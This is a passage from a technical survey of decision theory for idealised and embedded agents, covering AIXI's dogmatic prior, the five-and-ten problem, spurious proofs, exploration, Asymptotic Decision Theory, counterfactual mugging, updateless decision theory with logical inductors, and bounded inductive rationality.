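The mixture, which Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior, is still universal because every environment keeps some positive weight. While the agent follows π, both parts make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, ν keeps about 99% of the posterior for as long as the agent follows π. Deviating from π then has an expected value of less than 0.01, even if M_env assigns probability 1 to the right lever giving the maximum reward. If the left lever gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, AIXI keeps pulling it. AIXI abandons π only if the expected value of following π is less than about ε.

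The same trick can make AIXI bad at predicting bits. Suppose each correct prediction earns a reward of 1, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π then earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. The trick fails if the agent cares only about the next reward, because a threat of later punishment has no effect.

A second construction, the indifference prior, works for an agent that cares about only the first m steps. The universal machine combines the first m actions with random bits before passing them to the environment, so all policies have the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter consider the machine unnatural, since its shortest program has more than m bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates both constructions and adds a third, the Gödel prior, which stops AIXItl from taking any action. AIXItl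 is a computable variant of AIXI with limits on time and program length.

The choice of universal machine therefore matters much more for action than for prediction. With ε at 0.01, programs for the original machine need only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. This raises the bound on a sequence predictor's total squared error by about 2.4, but the same change of machine can leave AIXI with a poor reward at every step.

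An older argument for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival to it, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

They attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts later rewards has to start collecting rewards before it has learned enough to overcome its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, which draws an environment from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) also explores, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to 0 on any universal machine, but it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely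 to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The shortfall is also measured only against the best the agent can still achieve, so an agent that has entered an inescapable trap can satisfy the guarantee perfectly.

### The agent's own choice as a sentence

AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments in its mixture can contain a copy of it. An ordinary agent is a program that runs in the world it reasons about, and "the program outputs 10" can be written as a sentence of PA.

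Let Aₙ be the program's output on day n, and let Uₙ be the resulting utility, a number between 0 and 1. The most direct way to choose with a logical inductor is to calculate

Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a)

for every action a and output the action with the highest value. This is the expected utility conditional on "my program outputs a". Philosophers call the general rule evidential decision theory (EDT), because it recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

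The conditional expectation is a ratio whose denominator is the price of "Aₙ = a". If the market assigns a probability close to 0 to the agent taking a, the numerator and denominator are both close to 0, and a tiny error in either can change the result completely.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a simple example of what can go wrong. The agent can take 5 or 10, and its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so taking 5 yields 0.5 and taking 10 yields 1. The agent takes 5 if its expected utility conditional on taking 5 is higher than that conditional on taking 10, and takes 10 otherwise. It should take 10, but Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors it always takes 5.

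His construction is a version of the logical induction algorithm in which one trader starts with most of the wealth. This trader uses conditional contracts. The buyer of a contract on "U given 10" pays the price, then receives U dollars if the agent takes 10 or gets the money back if the agent takes 5.

Suppose the rich trader has $1,000, and all the traders that correctly predict high utility from taking 10 have $10 between them. The rich trader offers contracts on "U given 10" at $0.01 each. The others can buy at most 1,000 of them, and the rich trader has enough money to cover the possible loss. It also trades 1,000 contracts on "U given 5" at the correct price of $0.50. The agent compares $0.50 for taking 5 with $0.01 for taking 10, and takes 5.

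| | If the agent takes 5 | If the agent takes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich trader's contracts on "U given 10" | void, 0 | 1,000 × (0.01 − 1) = −$990 |
| Rich trader's contracts on "U given 5" | 1,000 × (0.50 − 0.50) = 0 | void, 0 |
| Rich trader's wealth afterwards | $1,000 | $10 |
| The other traders' wealth afterwards | $10 | $1,000 |

The outcomes in the second column never happen, so the rich trader loses nothing. It can repeat the same bets the next day if it learns the results in time, and otherwise it can bet only on days that are far enough apart. The forecast for 10 stays wrong because it prevents the only event that would refute it.

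Unlike AIXI with a dogmatic prior, this agent has nothing to learn about the outside world. PA proves "if Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1", but a logical inductor respects provable relations only in the sense that differences between the prices of equivalent sentences tend to 0. The ratios of those prices can still be wrong. Suppose "the agent takes 10" costs a millionth of a dollar, and "the agent takes 10 and U = 1" costs a hundred-millionth. The two sentences are provably equivalent, and their prices differ by less than a millionth of a dollar. Yet the probability of U = 1 given that the agent takes 10 is 1/100 instead of 1. Other traders can profit from the difference, but if the prices shrink fast enough from day to day, their total profit stays bounded.

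The example doesn't show that all logical inductors behave this way. A commenter, William_S, asked whether the rich trader is representative of the real difficulty. Sam Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to consider the worst case. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones, though he called this a difficult question. William_S also suggested giving money to traders who bet that each action has at least a small probability. Eisenstat answered that this wouldn't help, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes 10, not merely because the market considers it possible.

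### Spurious proofs

The problem is older than logical induction. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) analysed an agent that Vladimir Slepnev proposed in 2011. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which the next section covers.) The agent knows its own program and the program of its world. For each action a, it looks for a proof in PA of a sentence "if I take a, the utility is u", then takes the action with the highest u. The agent has an oracle that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence, so the search doesn't run forever.

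An "if ... then" sentence is true in logic whenever its first part is false. So if PA proves that the agent doesn't take 10, it also proves both "if I take 10, the utility is 0" and "if I take 10, the utility is a million". Benson-Tilsen calls such statements spurious counterfactuals. They can cause the choice that makes them true, because PA proves S whenever it proves "if S is provable, then S" (Löb's theorem).

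Let the utility be 5 for taking 5 and 10 for taking 10, and suppose the agent considers the utility 0 first when it evaluates 10. PA can then carry out the following argument:

1. The agent finds the correct proof that taking 5 gives 5.
2. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes 5. Then it is provable that it doesn't take 10, and so "if I take 10, the utility is 0" is provable too.
3. The agent finds this proof first, compares 5 with 0, and takes 5.
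4. So if it is provable that the agent takes 5, the agent takes 5.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes 5. PA proves only true sentences about programs, so the agent does take 5. Step 3 works only if PA can prove the order in which the agent considers the possible utilities.

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule, called "playing chicken with the universe", that blocks the argument. Before doing anything else, the agent checks for each action whether PA proves that the agent won't take it. If so, the agent takes that action immediately, which makes the proven statement false. Assuming that PA proves no falsehoods, no such proof exists, and the agent finds only genuine statements about consequences.

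Benson-Tilsen shows that the order of the search can have the same effect. If the agent considers the highest possible utility first for every action, a proof that it won't take 10 would lead it to record the highest utility for 10. The agent would then take 10, even though PA had proved it wouldn't. He also proves that, for agents of this kind, no other search order guarantees the best result in every case.

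He wasn't satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. The obvious analogue, taking any action with probability 0, doesn't cover the case where a market gives an action a positive probability that is far too small to be useful. Garrabrant considers exploration a better analogue.

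### Exploration

An agent that explores takes every action now and then, whatever it expects from it. Garrabrant's version chooses a small number ε and applies these rules in order:

- If Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε, take 5.
- If Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε, take 10.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation.

The agent doesn't need a source of randomness, because the traders can't reliably predict when it will explore. Let ε be 0.01. If the agent never took 10, the price of "Aₙ = 10" would eventually fall below one cent, and the second rule would make the agent take 10. A trader that bought shares to hold the price up would lose at least a cent per share every day. As with the self-referring sentences in the previous section, the price has to stay close to the threshold, and the agent explores about 1% of the time.

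In the ledger above, the rich trader loses $990 the first time the agent explores by taking 10. The traders who know the true value of 10 then have most of the money, and the agent learns to take 10. Garrabrant's result is that the lower density of the days on which the agent takes 5 is at most ε, meaning that the share of such days keeps returning to about ε or below.

The obvious drawback of exploration is that some actions are disastrous. An agent that tries a fatal option with probability 1% at each decision has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 decisions. Garrabrant was more concerned that exploration creates a second way of taking an action. The agent may take 10 because it expects the most from 10, or because an exploration rule required it. The two cases can differ in running time and, more importantly, in how predictable the action is.

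### Predictors of equal power

Newcomb's problem is a standard puzzle about predictable choices. A player can take an opaque box alone or together with a visible $1,000, and a predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if it expected the player to leave the $1,000. Garrabrant's version changes the agent's utility to

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000.

The agent still gets a little more for taking 10, but it gets far more if the market expects it to take 5. The predictor here is the agent's own logical inductor, so it knows exactly as much as the agent. With ε = 0.01, the utilities are:

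| What the agent usually does | Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) | Utility if it takes 5 | Utility if it takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes 5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| takes 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

An agent that usually takes 5 earns about 0.104. When it explores 10, the market's prediction stays the same because the exploration was unforeseen, and the agent earns 0.109. It concludes that 10 is better and switches. Once the market's prediction shifts to 10, the agent's utility drops to 0.011. Exploring 5 doesn't help it recover, because that is also unforeseen and the utility is only 0.006.

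The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to copy the agent. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent starts by cooperating, the opponent fails to predict its occasional exploratory defections, so they earn 3. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up with 1. Exploratory cooperation now earns 0, so the agent continues to defect.

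Causal decision theorists would say that the agent is right to take 10, because it should compare actions while holding fixed everything they can't influence, including earlier predictions. But the rule was supposed to take into account what an action reveals about the prediction. Exploration removes this connection, because exploratory actions are designed so that the market can't predict them. The agent's estimates are therefore accurate for exploratory actions but misleading about what would happen if it chose 5 as a regular policy.

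The problem disappears if the predictor is powerful enough to predict when the agent will explore. Exploring 5 then yields (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105 and exploring 10 yields 0.010, so the agent learns to take 5. The next section covers Garrabrant's second obstacle, which arises when such a predictor lacks information that the agent has.

### Using proofs and exploring less

In the comments on the post, cousin_it noted that an agent with an oracle for provability doesn't need the explicit chicken rule, and suggested that the first obstacle comes from approximating ideal reasoning, not from the ideal. Eisenstat agreed that ideas about provability can solve the basic five-and-ten problem. It is enough for the inductor to be propositionally consistent and to assign probability 1 to every sentence already proved.

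This works because "if Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1" has a short proof. Under Eisenstat's conditions, "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" must therefore have the same price as "Aₙ = 10". If that price is positive, their ratio is 1, and no trader can change it, however wealthy.

Eisenstat pointed out that the five-and-ten problem is only an illustration. The real aim is to handle decisions whose consequences the agent lacks the computing power to prove, so it has to generalise from experience. Proofs don't help there, and an action the agent never takes provides no experience. His solution therefore works for the five-and-ten problem but doesn't solve the general problem or fix the failure with predictors of equal power.

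Another reply is to explore less and less often. *Density Zero Exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, sets out two conflicting requirements. The agent must explore often enough that a trader who bets against good actions eventually runs out of money. But the probability of exploring must also tend to 0, or the agent never gets closer to choosing optimally.

Exploring on day n with probability 2^(−n) meets only the second requirement. The expected number of explorations over all time is 1, so a rich trader can survive them. With probability 1/n, the expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. But the trader can choose to bet only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the expected number is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. If the especially important decisions fall on those days, the agent may get all of them wrong.

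The solution is for the agent to explore infinitely often on every infinite set of days that a fast program can pick out. We give each such set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1, and the agent explores on the k-th day in X with probability at least p(X)/k. If the powers of 2 have weight 1/8, for example, it explores on the k-th of them with probability at least 1/(8k). The probability of exploring on day n is the sum of the terms p(X)/k over all the sets X that contain n. This probability tends to 0 as n grows, but the expected number of explorations within each set is infinite.

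The guarantee takes effect very slowly. In this example, the expected number of explorations across the first thousand powers of 2 is less than one, and the thousandth power of 2 has 302 digits. The method also assumes that actions have only short-term effects. If one action destroys all value forever, the agent must never take it, which contradicts the first requirement. Rare exploration is also no easier to predict than frequent exploration, so an equally powerful predictor causes the same problem as before.

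*A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* asks whether the agent will explore infinitely often, given that its exploration depends on market prices and not on true chance. The natural proof uses a trader that sells shares of "the agent explores today". If the agent explored only finitely often, the trader would collect the price every day and almost never have to pay out. But if the results take a long time to arrive, the trader has to limit its risk by waiting for each one before selling again. Since the share price keeps falling, these infrequent sales may bring in only a finite total. The post's author later withdrew the objection as not very relevant. It is enough if, for some infinite series of well-spaced decisions, the agent learns whether it explored on each one before the next is due. This resembles the feedback condition under which logical inductors are calibrated.

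### Asymptotic Decision Theory

Asymptotic Decision Theory (ADT), a proposal from late 2016, gives up conditioning on the agent's own action. It uses embedders, which are functions that take a policy as input and return the utility the world would give to an agent with that policy. ADT starts with a finite list of embedders and a finite list of policies. On each day it does the following:

1. It discards embedders that don't fit reality. To test an embedder, it inserts ADT itself and compares the expected result with the utility it expects actually to receive. The permitted difference shrinks to 0 over time.
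2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the policy with the highest expected utility.
3. It selects the embedder that promises the most and follows the best policy for it.

Suppose ADT has two embedders for the five-and-ten problem, one correct and one in which taking 10 gives 0. If ADT took 5 every day, both would match what it observed. But the correct embedder predicts a highest payoff of 1 and the other only 0.5, so ADT follows the correct one and takes 10. If ADT follows an embedder that predicts too high a payoff, it gets less than predicted and eventually discards that embedder.

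ADT also does well against a predictor of equal power. Inserting "always take 5" into the correct embedder changes the prediction along with the action and gives 0.105, compared with 0.010 for "always take 10". ADT therefore learns to take 5 without needing to explore.

The optimism in step 3 works only for a finite list of embedders. Suppose pressing a button always gives an electric shock, and the list includes, for every k, an embedder in which the button gives k shocks and then rewards every later press. After any number of shocks, some embedder predicts rewards starting with the next press, so ADT keeps pressing. One might penalise complicated embedders, as some algorithms for choosing among infinitely many options do, but this would require a new analysis.

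The original proof that ADT does at least as well as every policy on its list also contains an error. It assumes that a random mixture of two policies with the same value also has that value. Suppose the agent earns 1 if it makes the same move as an opponent who chooses independently with the same probabilities, and 0 otherwise. "Always left" and "always right" both earn 1, but the original version of ADT would toss a coin between them, which earns only 0.5 on average.

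In a stranger counterexample, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects ADT not to take. One box is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10. ADT takes the shiny box about half the time. Each box then appears to be worth $505, yet ADT receives only about $5 on average, while an agent that always takes the plain box gets about $505. The problem seems unfair because the predictor targets one decision theory. If it instead predicted whoever is choosing, no theory could do better than $10. So the example refutes the theorem but is only weak evidence against following ADT.

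A more serious worry arises in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. *Where Does ADT Go Wrong* argues that two ADT agents crash. One of the embedders is a "spoofer", in which the opponent responds to whatever policy we insert. Inserting "always go straight" makes the opponent swerve, which is the best possible result. Inserting ADT itself reproduces the real situation, so the spoofer passes the test in step 1. Both agents choose the spoofer because it has the highest predicted payoff, and both go straight.

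Whether this happens depends on which embedders ADT may use. Suppose an embedder must give nearly the same utility to any two policies that take the same action. An ADT agent that keeps going straight acts just like "always go straight", so the spoofer would have to predict a swerving opponent for both. The crashes would show that this prediction is false, and ADT would discard the spoofer. Without this restriction, the spoofer can predict a crash for ADT and success for "always go straight", and it passes the test forever. But the restriction also excludes many ordinary problems. In either case, someone has to supply the list of embedders, which means specifying in advance how the world would respond to policies the agent doesn't follow, and a decision theory was supposed to work that out.

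### Is conditioning the right standard?

ADT's estimate for a policy can differ from what the agent expects given that it follows the policy. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that a bookmaker can exploit any agent for which the two differ, and concludes that EDT gives the right answers about hypothetical actions. This argument supports the original rule, but it doesn't provide a way to get accurate conditional expectations for actions the agent never takes. A later section covers a rule that doesn't need conditional beliefs.

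The essay also acknowledges that EDT behaves foolishly in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge and 0 if it stays. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. Since PA is presumably consistent, crossing is safe. But suppose PA proved "if I cross, the bridge blows up". An agent that relies on PA's proofs would then cross only if PA also proved that crossing is good, in which case PA would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if it is provable that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing leads to an explosion". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up. The agent therefore never crosses, which is the only reason this conditional is true.

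## Choosing before the computation is done: updatelessness about logical facts

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses badly because it misjudges an action it never takes. An agent may also know exactly what each action leads to and still make a choice that it would have wanted to prevent a day earlier. This can happen when a reward depends on what the agent would have done if it had learned something else. Updateless decision theories handle such cases by having the agent choose a policy using its beliefs from before an observation, instead of choosing an act using its beliefs from after it. This is easy to define for ordinary observations, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition for cases where the agent learns the result of a computation.

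### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, who never lies and can predict what a person would do in any situation, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega gives the player $10,000 if the player would have paid $100 on tails. On tails, Omega asks for the $100 and offers nothing in return. The coin has landed tails, and the player must decide whether to pay.

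| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the coin has landed tails, only the tails column matters, where paying only loses money. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent using causal or evidential decision theory therefore refuses to pay, while one using updateless decision theory (UDT) pays. According to a later LessWrong entry, people generally agree that a player who can commit in advance to paying should do so, but they disagree about a player who made no commitment.

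Now suppose the parity of a very distant digit of pi replaces the coin, with odd for heads and even for tails. A player who can't calculate the digit gives each parity a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is again worth $4,950. The policy has positive value whenever the probability of an odd digit is above 1/101. But once the player calculates that the digit is even, that probability is 0, and the case in which the policy earns money is a contradiction.

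It is also less clear what Omega has to predict. If the digit is odd and Omega simulates the player, including the player's calculation of the digit, the simulated player also finds that it is odd. A player who pays only if the digit is odd then wins $10,000 when it is odd and loses nothing when it is even. To restore the puzzle, Omega has to replace the part of the player's program that calculates the digit with the false answer "even".

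In the discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, one commenter objected that the question "what would you do if you had verified that the digit is even?" has no answer if the digit is odd. Another participant suggested that Omega could go by whichever statement has the shorter proof: "if it is even, the player pays" or "if it is even, the player refuses". Both are theorems if the digit is odd, because their first part is false. For a distant digit, the shorter proof will normally be the one that examines the player's program, since the other requires calculating the digit. The rule becomes unreliable when the digit is easy to calculate.

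### Keeping the prior and choosing a policy

Updateless theories, as Yudkowsky, in *Updateless decision theories*, defines them, maximise over policies, which are functions from sense inputs to actions. In the Bayesian case, the agent has a prior P over possible worlds w and chooses the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(w) · U(w, π),

where U(w, π) is the utility in world w if the agent follows π. The agent never updates P. When it observes something, it looks up the action that π prescribes. In counterfactual mugging this yields the $4,950 policy, and the agent pays on tails.

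*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes several versions of UDT. In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each action separately by its expected utility under the prior. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses the whole policy at once, which matters when an action has a good result only if the agent also acts suitably in some other situation. In UDT 2, the agent represents policies as programs and decides how long to think before choosing one.

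A policy for a coin flip has only two entries, which an agent can write down and follow later without further thought. Logical facts are harder, because the later agent has done calculations that the earlier one couldn't do. The earlier agent has to choose a program, since it can't list all the proofs it might find and choose a response to each. This hands control to a more powerful reasoner whose behavior the earlier agent can't fully foresee.

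### Garrabrant's second obstacle

Garrabrant's second obstacle to decision-making with logical inductors is a version of counterfactual mugging with two inductors. The agent uses P, and the predictor uses a much more powerful inductor Q. Each day n has a random bit bₙ, about which PA is silent. The agent knows bₙ when it acts, but Q learns it only much later. Q can, however, predict exactly what the agent would do for either value of the bit. The agent again takes 5 or 10, and its utility is

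Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · bₙ · Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1000.

If the bit is 1, the agent thus gets a large bonus for being the kind of agent that takes 5 when the bit is 0. Leaving exploration aside, the four possible policies have these values:

| If bₙ = 0 | If bₙ = 1 | Utility when bₙ = 0 | Utility when bₙ = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take 10 | take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| take 10 | take 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |
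| take 5 | take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.0550 |
| take 5 | take 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

The last policy is best, but an agent that maximises conditional expected utility ends up almost always taking 10. If the bit is 0, there is no bonus, and 10 is worth more than 5. If the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit were 0. Its action now doesn't affect that, so 10 is again worth more. Exploration can't correct this, because the agent's estimates are already accurate.

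Before learning the bit, the same agent would want to commit to taking 5 if the bit is 0. Garrabrant considers this a serious fault in a decision theory, since the agent would rather replace itself with one that follows a different theory. He also thinks such situations are common. For example, people may refuse to answer a question even when they have no secret, so that their silence gives nothing away when they do have one. Bluffing in poker works similarly.

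A Bayesian agent could return to its prior over bₙ and choose the best row of the table. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its first prices may be arbitrarily bad and its later prices don't follow from them by conditioning. (Eisenstat's prior does condition on proofs, but can't learn to trust a reliable program.)

Early prices also don't reflect any careful estimate of what each policy would lead to. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* points out that the traders active on day n can bet on only polynomially many sentences, but the number of questions of the form "what happens if I take this action in that situation?" grows exponentially with the length of the situation's description.

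### Universal inductors

Garrabrant first tried to fix this by building an inductor that has a prior. In *Universal Inductors*, he defines a universal inductor as a computable sequence of probability distributions P₁, P₂, ... over infinite bit strings. The corresponding prices must form a logical inductor over a deductive process that never releases anything. The bits have no fixed meaning. If we let bit k stand for sentence k, conditioning the same distributions on the theorems of PA or of set theory gives a logical inductor over that theory.

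Unlike ordinary inductors, universal inductors are true probability distributions on every day. An agent could therefore treat theorems as observations and choose a policy using the distribution before conditioning on them, as UDT does with the result of a coin flip.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this doesn't work. Like M, a powerful universal inductor predicts the digits of pi from their pattern alone, even if its input doesn't include the fact that the axioms of PA hold. A string that agrees with pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer program than pi, because the program must also specify where the change occurs. For a typical position near the trillionth, this takes about 40 extra bits. In a mixture like M, the string with the wrong digit would have a relative weight of very roughly one in a trillion, far below the 1/101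 that would justify paying.

Like coherent probabilities, the distributions represent uncertainty about which theory is true, but the agent needs uncertainty about what a computation will output. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reports that thinking about universal inductors in this puzzle raised doubts about whether full updatelessness is achievable.

### Averaging over a sequence of problems

Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) uses no prior. It assumes a trusted theory that gives the utility the agent would have received under any other strategy, which sets aside the question of how to evaluate untaken actions. The agent considers a sequence of problems, such as logical muggings with consecutive digits of pi. About half of the digits are odd, so always paying earns about $4,950 per problem, while always refusing earns nothing.

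The agent has a finite list of strategies and a margin ε. On each round, it calculates the average utility each strategy would have earned on all the problems so far. It keeps its current strategy unless another strategy's average is higher by more than ε.

Demski proves that if each strategy's average converges and the effects of early mistakes eventually fade away, the agent's long-run average is at most ε below that of the best strategy on the list. Once the averages have nearly settled, every switch raises the long-run average by at least some fixed amount, so the agent can switch only finitely many times. It then stays with a strategy that no other beats by more than ε.

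The result depends on the choice of sequence. If we keep only the muggings with even digits, paying loses $100 every time and the agent learns to refuse, although each problem is the same as before. Demski compares the sequence to a prior, since it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for, and he doubts that anyone will find a "universal" sequence. The method also ignores a single early decision whose effects last forever, because no later choice can change them. It also assumes a theory of untaken actions, which we did not find in the previous section.

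### Choosing a policy with early prices

Seven months later, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposed using an ordinary inductor twice. To make decision n, the agent first runs the inductor to a day f(n) much earlier than n, such as the logarithm of n. It uses that day's prices to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the later prices Pₙ as input and outputs an action. It then runs the inductor to day n and follows the policy. Occasionally, it explores by picking a policy at random.

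If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, the agent uses the prices of day 20 to choose its policy for problem 1,500,000. The market may not yet trade in sentences about so large a number on day 20, so the agent uses prices for sentences about an unspecified problem x with f(x) = 20, which could be any from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. The policy can deal with the details of the actual problem later. Demski also has to add new policies to the list slowly. If there are too many, the policy with the highest estimate is probably one whose estimate is too high, and traders need time to find and correct such errors.

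With this method, the agent learns to pay in the logical mugging if the digit is too hard for the market on day f(n) to predict. It also does well against a weaker predictor that it could simulate. Suppose the predictor puts money in a box in proportion to its confidence that the agent will take only that box. An agent that decides by its latest prices can work out what is in the box, so it takes everything on offer, and the predictor learns to leave the box empty. If f(n) is small enough, the predictor can work out which policy the agent chooses, so the early market does best by choosing a policy of taking one box.

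Whether the method works depends on the choice of f. If f(n) is too late, the market has already determined the digit. When it prices "the digit is odd" below about one cent, the policy of paying looks like a loss and the agent refuses. If f(n) is too early, the market has learned too little about Omega, money or its own program to identify a good policy. A slower-growing f makes the method work for digits that are easier to compute, but the agent then takes longer to start choosing sensibly. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" and offers no principle for choosing f.

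In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier market, at day f(f(n)), to decide how to use the one at day f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra layers give more protection against learning too much, but leave the first decision to a market with even less information. He considered the general problem "fundamentally unsolvable", because an agent can know exactly which facts to ignore only if it has already thought about them or started with the right prior by luck. Demski preferred to look for a method that fits human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore.

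Policy selection also seems to fail in a version of Troll Bridge where the troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses in order to explore. The early market eventually finds a proof, again by Löb's theorem, that crossing is bad, and a slower f only delays this. Paul Christiano doubted the argument, and Demski, who had not checked the proof in detail, agreed it needed more work.

### Asking an early market about later questions

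*UDT1.01* looks for early beliefs that an agent can consult later about questions the early market never considered. The agent needs some time to think about a new question, but unlimited time would let it work out the digit. *UDT1.01* therefore proposes allowing thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. The position of the trillionth digit takes only 13 digits to write, so the agent has far too little time to calculate that digit's parity, and it pays. If the sequence instead alternates between zeros and ones, the agent sees the answer almost immediately and refuses to pay.

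The boundary then depends on how Omega phrases the question. If Omega specifies the billionth digit by writing a billion tally marks, the agent has enough time to calculate the digit and keeps its money.

In a standard inductor, traders can base their bets on any prices, so we can't compute the price of one new sentence without computing the rest. *UDT1.01* places the sentences in a hotel with infinitely many floors, with sentences of length k on floor k. A trader on a given floor may look only at prices from the same or lower floors, on the same or earlier days. It carries its money upwards and decides how much to leave on each floor. We can then find any one price by solving finitely many price problems of finite size.

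The restriction stops traders from using the price of a long sentence to correct that of a short one, which removes some of the arguments that keep an inductor's expectations consistent. A trader that bets on extremely long sentences also has to wait extremely long for its money, and can't correct other prices in the meantime. Early beliefs about very late questions will therefore be worthless. *UDT1.01* suggests that the agent should ignore these beliefs and consult a later version of itself, but leaves open how to arrange this.

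### Racing to decide first

In *Conceptual Problems*, Demski argues that the difficulty lies in the idea of updatelessness and not just in the choice of f. UDT is supposed to avoid updating, but thinking longer is a kind of updating. The agent's early beliefs would at least have to reflect how unreliable they are, so that it doesn't rush into a policy. Logical induction gives essentially no such guarantee for early days.

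His other objection is about situations with several agents. In the game of chicken, an updateless driver can commit to going straight, and an opponent who learns of this and responds to it will swerve. If both drivers are updateless, each wants to commit first, which Demski describes as a race to make "the most uninformed decision". But each also wants to understand how the other will respond, and they have to choose whole policies, which is harder than choosing single actions, with less time and knowledge.

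Agents usually learn to coordinate by playing a game repeatedly, in reality or in imagination, which requires them to update on what they find. Repetition doesn't guarantee a good result, because repeated games have many equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone. Demski still thinks agents should be updateless about ordinary observations, but no longer thinks this makes sense for logical facts. He is uncomfortable with treating the two differently, and suggests that agents might instead learn from experience to make the choices UDT recommends in cases where UDT is right.

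### The case for refusing

Others hold that an agent which knows the digit is even should keep its $100, so there is nothing to repair. One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* explained why logical facts may differ from coins. With a coin, the updateless agent considers a fixed collection of possible worlds and learns from the toss only which one it is in, so the value of the policy over the whole collection stays the same. When the agent calculates the digit, it learns that some of those worlds were never possible, which changes the policy's value. The commenter didn't know how to weigh the earlier valuation against the later one, but thought the answer in this puzzle was not to pay. Another participant would pay even if the digit were as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, as long as he could verify that Omega had honestly tried to choose at random.

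*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* gives the main argument on the other side. If a weak agent writes the program for a stronger one that will face the logical mugging, it will write a program that pays. A strong agent that refuses is therefore not what its designer wanted. But the strong agent should calculate the digit if someone offers it a plain bet on the digit's parity, so it can't remain ignorant of the digit in every situation.

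More recent work includes arguments for and against updatelessness. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, grants that an agent should be updateless if it only wants to maximise expected value under a given prior. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can't escape a bad prior and find it harder to coordinate. *Coherent Care* argues for UDT over causal and evidential decision theory, but allows some forms of updating. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their own properties over time, and study several versions of UDT.

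Refusing is consistent, but it doesn't avoid the problem of timing. An agent that would refuse after calculating the digit still has reason to commit to paying if it foresees the offer before it knows the digit. Whether it pays therefore depends on how much it knew when it first considered the offer. Policy selection leaves this same question to the choice of f.

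## Learning which choices pay: bounded inductive rationality

An agent that chooses by conditional expected utility needs accurate beliefs about actions it doesn't take, and a logical inductor doesn't reliably supply them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that doesn't need such beliefs. Like a logical inductor, the agent runs a market, but the participants bid for the right to make its next choice instead of betting on sentences. A participant that wins the bidding and chooses 10 pays its bid and receives whatever taking 10 yields.

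### Rewards without counterfactuals

In each round t, the agent faces a decision problem, which is a finite set of options. It chooses one and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The model includes no reward for the options the agent does not choose.

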